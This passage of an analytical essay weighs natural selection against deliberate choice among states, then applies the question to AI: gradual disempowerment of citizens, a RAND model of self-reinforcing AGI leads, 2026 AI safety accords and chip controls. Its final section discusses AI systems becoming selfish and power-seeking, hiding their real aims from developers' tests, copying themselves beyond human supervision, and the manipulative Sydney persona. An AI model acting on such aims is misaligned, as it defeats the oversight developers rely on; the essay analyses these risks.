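Part of Hanson's account does involve drift in the geneticist's sense. By the biologists' rule of thumb, a custom's disadvantage would have to be 1,500 times larger for selection to remove it reliably among 200 national cultures than among 300,000 cultures of equal size. One reader of *Culture-Oriented History* objects that with only 10 or 20 influential civilisations, selection can no longer explain anything, just as the laws of heat don't hold for 20 molecules. He would stop using the language of adaptation and ask directly which qualities make a civilisation stronger or better.

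### Whether deliberate correction can replace selection

Societies may not need selection if they can find and correct their own mistakes. Governments removed lead from petrol because researchers had shown that it harmed children, and no country had to collapse first. Such corrections take decades at most, far less than the centuries over which states form and collapse.

Hanson answers that selection shaped people's goals and ways of reasoning together, so improving the reasoning without changing the goals can make behaviour less adaptive. Contraception, for example, helps people have the number of children they want, which may be too few to maintain the population. Research can show a government how to raise the birth rate, but not how many children its citizens should want. Hanson adds that people who care about their distant descendants need to have some. That is a good reason to avoid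 dying out, but a society can survive without becoming fitter than all the others.

His *Will Design Escape Selection?* raises a separate objection to large-scale planning, arguing that overriding competition is hard and that the complex organisations people build to do it "rot" over time. A world government strong enough to control competition would probably prevent people from settling other stars, since distant colonies could escape its control. It would then slowly decay and take civilisation down with it.

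This has some support from Scheffer and his colleagues, who found that premodern states became more likely to collapse as they aged, although the risk levelled off. When one of these states fell, others survived and could replace it, but a world government would have no neighbours to replace it. Assadi is more hopeful about permanence, partly because he thinks future AI systems might preserve a society's values without drifting.

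Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, also think people could gain lasting control over history. The title refers to a shift after which deliberate, far-sighted decisions determine which new forces shape the world. This would require a sufficiently powerful actor or coalition that understood how such forces arise, cared about the distant future and could coordinate well enough to act. The actor would not have to be a single ruler and might be a democracy with well-informed voters.

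Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D say that the world falls far short of all three requirements today. They cite the American constitution, the abolition of slavery and the rise of communism as earlier attempts to steer history that had important consequences nobody expected. Even so, they think the transition is very likely to happen eventually, for better or worse, and would probably be permanent, because those in control could stop rival forces from growing. This is where they differ most from Hanson, who expects the danger to come from inside. Their definition does require whoever is in control to manage the forces that emerge within their own organisation, but no organisation could do that for long if Hanson is right about rot.

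### Whether states can choose well

Scholars of organisations disagree about how much foresight achieves. Miles Kahler's *Evolution, Choice, and International Change* (1999) describes a range of theories, starting with "hard Darwinian" ones in which the environment determines almost every outcome. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, for example, argued that when the future is very uncertain, attempts to adapt may be no better than random changes. On that view, a government's reforms resemble mutations, and only later events show which were useful.

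The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter combined blind and deliberate processes in their theory of firms, which Kahler thinks could extend to states. In their theory, a firm follows routines, looks for new ones when it is doing badly, and keeps those it adopts. Kahler objects that nobody can say how fixed a routine must be. If it never changes, the firm cannot adapt, but if it changes too easily, selection has nothing stable to act on. Lewis and Steinmo (2012) combine the two processes differently, arguing that human thought keeps producing the new variants on which selection acts.

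Choice has an advantage over selection because it can take future benefits into account. The book chapter *Choice, Selection, and Learning* explains that people choose by predicting the consequences of their options, whereas selection depends on how well the alternatives are doing now. A government can therefore pay for schools that bring no benefit for fifteen years, even though selection would count against them until then. But a government that predicts badly can also spend fifteen years on something useless.

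A state may also see its problem but be unable to act. Peter Gourevitch, writing in the same book as Kahler, discusses the eighteenth-century Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block any decision. Historians often cite this rule as one reason Poland never built an army that could resist Russia, Prussia and Austria. Poland finally abolished the rule in 1791, but Russia invaded the next year and the last partition followed in 1795. Gourevitch explains such delays by arguing that people invest in existing institutions and resist changes that would make those investments worthless.

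Jason Sharman, who did the fieldwork in micro-states, also doubts that states learn well from war. In *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that victory and defeat result from complex and changing combinations of causes, and that many of the most important, such as leadership and morale, are intangible. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing the book in *The West was lucky to win*, adds that people looking back tend to assume that whatever the winner did was correct.

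To learn from a war, a government must work out why the winner won, and the cause must be something the government can copy. The people who benefit from the old system must also give way, and the next war must resemble the last. If each of these conditions has a 70 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, all four will be met only about 24 percent of the time.

States learn more easily when results are frequent and easy to measure. Nearly every country vaccinates children every year, so a health ministry can compare its results with those of many others. A general staff may have only one major war in a generation to learn from. States can therefore be good at choosing vaccines and tax systems but poor at choosing how to organize their armies.

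### How choice and selection combine

The Price equation shows how choice and selection can act on the same trait at once. Suppose 100 countries have equal economies, 50 of them restrict nuclear power, and the restrictions slow their growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. After 50 years, selection will have reduced those countries' share of the world economy from 50 percent to 48.75 percent. If two of the other countries then choose to restrict nuclear power, the share held by countries with restrictions rises to about 50.8 percent, which more than reverses the effect of selection.

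Farming could have spread with an equally small advantage of 0.1 percent a year. To stop its spread, about one farmer in a thousand would have had to return to hunting and gathering every year for thousands of years. That soon became impossible in many places, because farming had raised the population above what wild food could support. By contrast, a country that restricts nuclear power can reverse the decision. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and began restarting some in 2015.

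Choice can also change which traits selection favours. A world government could tax an unwanted practice heavily enough to make it a disadvantage, which would reverse the sign of the covariance part of the equation. If defenders had a strong advantage over attackers, the covariance would be close to zero, because communities could survive with or without the practice. An agreement among states could have either effect, but only while the states with the most to gain from breaking it complied.

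## Great powers equipped with advanced AI

A country can restrict nuclear power without losing much ground to its rivals. It could lose much more by restricting artificial intelligence (AI), because governments expect AI to strengthen economies, armies and administrations at the same time. There are also few leading AI powers, and among five powers, a trait with a 10 percent advantage is only slightly more likely to spread to all of them than one with no advantage. If competition among these powers determines how they use AI, it could change how states treat their citizens as well as which state is strongest.

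### How states could stop needing their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seized power. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper holds that this dependence made states more responsive, because a government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

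AI could weaken this dependence in three areas. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to keep their people productive. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or side with a coup, but automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that check. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complex for citizens to understand without AI of their own. Elections could continue even as politicians relied more on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state treats its people as a threat or an inconvenience, and they lose even basic freedoms.

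Their main evidence is the record of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and no state has yet been able to do without its citizens in all these roles at once.

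### Whether the argument needs natural selection

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why governments would hand over so much to AI. One is geopolitical competition, since a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind one that relies on AI. The others are cheaper, faster administration and greater control. AI officials, if the government can control them, don't take bribes or build up power of their own. The last two reasons would remain even if states stopped competing.

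None of the three requires natural selection. When a government automates its army because it fears a rival, it changes its own policy, but no state dies or leaves a successor. In the Price equation, this is change within lineages. If five powers all automated at the same pace, citizens could lose influence in all of them while the covariance term stayed at zero.

Kulveit and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They apply it to decision-makers at every level, including managers and officials. Among states, displacement would be a kind of selection, at least if states are weighted by size. When discussing remedies, they make a milder version of the claim, that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end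 up in the countries whose citizens have the least influence.

How far a cautious country would fall behind depends on how much faster AI makes economies grow. If one of five equal powers refuses to automate and grows by 2 percent a year while the other four grow by 3 percent, its share of their combined economy falls from 20 to 17 percent in 20 years. If the other four grow by 7 percent, its share falls to 9 percent. A determined government could accept the smaller loss, but the larger one might frighten it into automating long before selection eliminated the country.

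Selection has a clearer role in Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture. They argue that customs which badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This group selection gave people some protection, which would weaken if AI systems could spread a custom without a healthy human community to support it.

A similar argument applies to states. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 article by MacInnes and others, who argue that an apparently beneficial technology can make people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. In the past, states that educated and enriched their people may have gained an advantage because those people made them stronger. If AI removed that link, selection could stop favouring such states or begin to favour states whose people are poor and uneducated.

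### How the AI powers differ

Governments already regulate AI in different ways. The United States relies heavily on voluntary commitments, although some of its states, such as California, have binding laws. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It largely leaves the companies to police themselves but mentions possible future laws.

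The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public must undergo a security assessment and keep the chatbots' output in line with "core socialist values".

These differences concern how governments treat AI companies, whereas the trait that matters to the argument about disempowerment is how far a state can do without its citizens. The leading powers still vary little in that trait, because they all tax human workers and recruit human soldiers. Selection has little to act on until some automate much more than others.

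Older differences could still become important, such as the United States holding competitive elections while China has a single ruling party. If AI made one of the two countries dominant, its political system would become more influential, even if its lead came from better chips or more electricity. The political system would then have spread by hitchhiking, much as parliaments lasted in island states because the sea protected those states.

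### AI as a means of preserving values

Assadi argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let a society pass on its values with far less change than before. He defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people can. If AGI systems did most of the work, made the most important decisions and enforced the laws, and if their goals stayed the same, the society's values could stay the same too. He would count this as humanity choosing its future, provided some group of people had decided on the goals.

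Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Writing preserves only some of what people meant, and books and files can be lost. AGI systems need not age, and they could correct errors in their data and protect the computers they run on. People could copy them exactly, or reset them to an earlier version if their goals drifted.

Exact copying would matter most when a state split. If each breakaway kept 90 percent of its parent's rules, a state ten splits removed from the original would keep about 35 percent of them. If each kept 99.9 percent, that state would still have about 99 percent. Rules copied this accurately would stay stable enough for selection among states to act on them.

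However, exact copying would not help selection if every power ran the same AGI system, because a new state would then resemble its parent no more than it resembled any other state. And if states never changed, there would be no new variants for competition to select from.

The ease of copying could also have the opposite effect. In another of Assadi's scenarios, digital minds become the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers, and competition makes them evolve quickly. Those that focus better, enjoy work more or fear failure more might be copied more often, and the goals of digital minds might eventually shift in ways that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete.

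Which scenario is more likely depends on how strong competition remains. A government that keeps resetting its AI to its founders' values may fall behind one that lets its AI change. Preserving values for a very long time therefore seems to require weak competition, an agreement with rivals, or a lead so large that the government can ignore them.

### Whether exporting a model reproduces the state

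AI models are the most literal example of copying now under way. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run an exact copy. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two US House committees issued a report on these models on 20 November.

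The chairs found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight alternatives.

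When an American company uses a Chinese model to answer its customers, the model has reproduced but China has not, because the United States does not begin to tax, police or choose its leaders as China does. The company may also retrain its copy, which is a change within the model's lineage. Even without producing offspring, China could gain influence from widespread adoption of its models, for instance if they favoured its view of world events.

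Exporting an AI model would come closer to copying the exporting state if a foreign government used the model to assess taxes, decide court cases or direct its police. This would resemble Japan's borrowing from Prussia for its 1889 constitution, but the model would also carry rules that a constitution leaves out. Descent might also be easier to trace, because a government that ran mainly on one imported system would have one main parent, whereas drafters of constitutions borrow from many countries.

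It also matters who controls the copy. If a developer runs a model in its own data centre and sells access, it can change the model or shut it off for all its customers. A foreign government that depends on such a service is partly an extension of the supplier, like a stem still attached to the parent plant by a runner. Published weights are more like a separate plant, because the new owner can keep and modify them whatever the developer does.

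### When an early lead becomes permanent

A power could also gain from AI without anyone copying it, by growing much richer than its rivals. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it becomes self-reinforcing. Sytsma measures success by income, which is closer to Rendall's expected influence than to a count of successors.

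The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

Change in x = λₓx + βz

Change in z = λ_z z + ρx

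Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use. Each λ term describes how its gap would change by itself, and is negative if imitation tends to close that gap. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improvements in its AI increase that use. Even if both λ terms are negative, the lead grows when βρ > λₓλ_z.

For example, suppose each gap closes at 20 percent a year when left alone, so that λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, two equal gaps shrink at 10 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the same gaps grow at 10 percent a year, even though imitation is equally fast. A shortage of hardware can produce another feedback loop, in which the richer bloc buys more computing capacity, uses more AI and becomes richer still.

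Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing uncertain values at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of them, the blocs tended back towards equality. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the rest, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer by year 20.

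These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. He drew λₓ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five in eight draws were positive. A positive value means that a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing, as it would be if AI sped up AI research, often called an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive value. Based on the expected number of draws of each kind, the gap became that large in about 78 percent of simulations with a positive value and only about 5 percent of those with a negative one. If imitation keeps closing gaps in AI quality, a hundredfold gap is therefore unlikely, even by this model.

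The model also assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human workers, and it leaves out alliances. Great powers have often united against a state that was pulling ahead, so real followers might do better than the simulated one.

If a hundredfold gap did open, it would transform the population of states without any state dying. If two blocs started with equal incomes, the leader's share of their combined income would rise from half to 99 percent, and its distinctive institutions would then prevail. The effective number of competitors, calculated from economists' measure of market concentration, would fall from two to 1.02, leaving almost no variation for later selection.

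But the leader's institutions may not have caused its lead. Sytsma assumes that one bloc has a head start, which might come from good universities or efficient capital markets, but might also come from where a few researchers happened to live. In the simulations with fast investment, a three-month head start produced a hundredfold gap 46 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a two-year head start. Strong economic feedback can therefore turn a small lead gained by chance into a large one, and the spread of the leader's political system would then be drift rather than selection.

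### Choice under the pressure of rivalry

Governments and companies are making deliberate choices about AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems on 21 September 2026. The White House accord followed eight days later. Reuters reported in December that the accord's signers had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

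The accord does little to slow the competition. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Basu describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced models. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to its text in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. The signers also promised to share warnings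 of serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement. This matters more than its weak wording, because an agreement cannot prevent a race between the two strongest powers if neither has joined it. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China belong to the G20, but membership does not oblige them to accept the standards.

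Other agreements are part of the rivalry. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports, citing the Financial Times. If such blocs hold together, states within each may cooperate closely, but even fewer units will compete.

American controls on chip exports are also deliberate and aim to weaken a competitor. Since 19 November, the latest rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. One of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major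 releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Sytsma's simulations suggest that such measures would be much less effective if the lead came from an intelligence explosion. He let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand its hardware. Among simulations that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest version of this policy prevented it in 93 percent of those without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of those with one. If the United States is the leader, the American controls would instead tend to widen the gap, because they hold back the follower.

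Chip controls show that a government can choose freely and still be constrained by competition. American officials could have decided against the rule, but without a rival they would have had little reason to adopt it. A better test of whether choice can override rivalry would be whether a great power gives up a useful AI capability that its rival keeps. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call requires this.

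Over the next few decades, deliberate choices made under pressure from rivals seem more likely than selection to determine how the great powers use AI, because governments can copy or outlaw a system within a few years, while great powers have usually risen and fallen over decades. The main exception would be a rapid, self-reinforcing lead of the kind Sytsma models. In the earlier example of five powers, if the other four grew 26 percentage points faster than the cautious one, the cautious power's share would fall below 1 percent within 20 years. Selection would then be extremely fast, but it might favour whichever powers happened to start first.

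### Whether AI systems and firms meet the conditions better

AI systems might undergo natural selection more readily than the states that use them. Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there are many different systems, new versions keep features of older ones, and developers and users copy some more than others. He also expects them to evolve much faster than living things, because their generations can be very short. He concludes that the most successful AI systems will tend to preserve themselves, seek power and compete with people, because natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.

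Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but that this would not necessarily make AI selfish. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process is more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how faithfully traits are copied and whether success depends on a thing's own characteristics. They class empires and human societies as marginal cases, because these grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction. Reproduction is clearer for AI models, because copying a model's file creates a distinct new copy. But developers borrow freely from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which makes lines of descent hard to trace.

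Their main objection is that people decide which systems to copy. They compare this to dog breeding, in which owners kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing, so the survivors are mostly tame. Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet it selects against selfishness. They say Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

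Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI can be dangerous. Some owners breed dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that selfish systems could well win if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, and then compete for computing power and money over many generations.

An intelligent system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the argument assumes what it sets out to explain. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from. But if training produced a few selfish systems by accident, developers who removed only the ones that behaved selfishly in tests would keep any that hid their selfishness.

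Kulveit and colleagues describe a case with elements of both accounts. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The personality spread without any developer choosing to copy it, which broadly fits Hendrycks's argument. But companies now usually act as a breeder would and adjust their models to suppress it.

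Boudry and Friederich point out that market competition can reward safety. Airlines became safer partly because passengers avoided dangerous ones. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear reactors also became safer, largely through regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works.

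The reply is less reassuring when rival states do the breeding. Passengers could make airlines safer because the airlines needed their money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments may come to need their citizens much less. A government might then select AI systems mainly for their usefulness against a rival or in keeping order at home. People would still choose which systems reproduced, but competition would shape their choices.

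AI firms also meet some of the conditions for natural selection better than states do. Firms fail far more often, and people who leave one to found another take its methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the founders of Mistral came from Google DeepMind and Meta. But a new firm's founders often come from several firms, and they may have left because they wanted to do things differently. There are also about as few leading AI firms as great powers. In a group of six firms, a lawsuit or one failed product could eliminate the firm with the best safety practices, and those practices would disappear unless another firm had already copied them.
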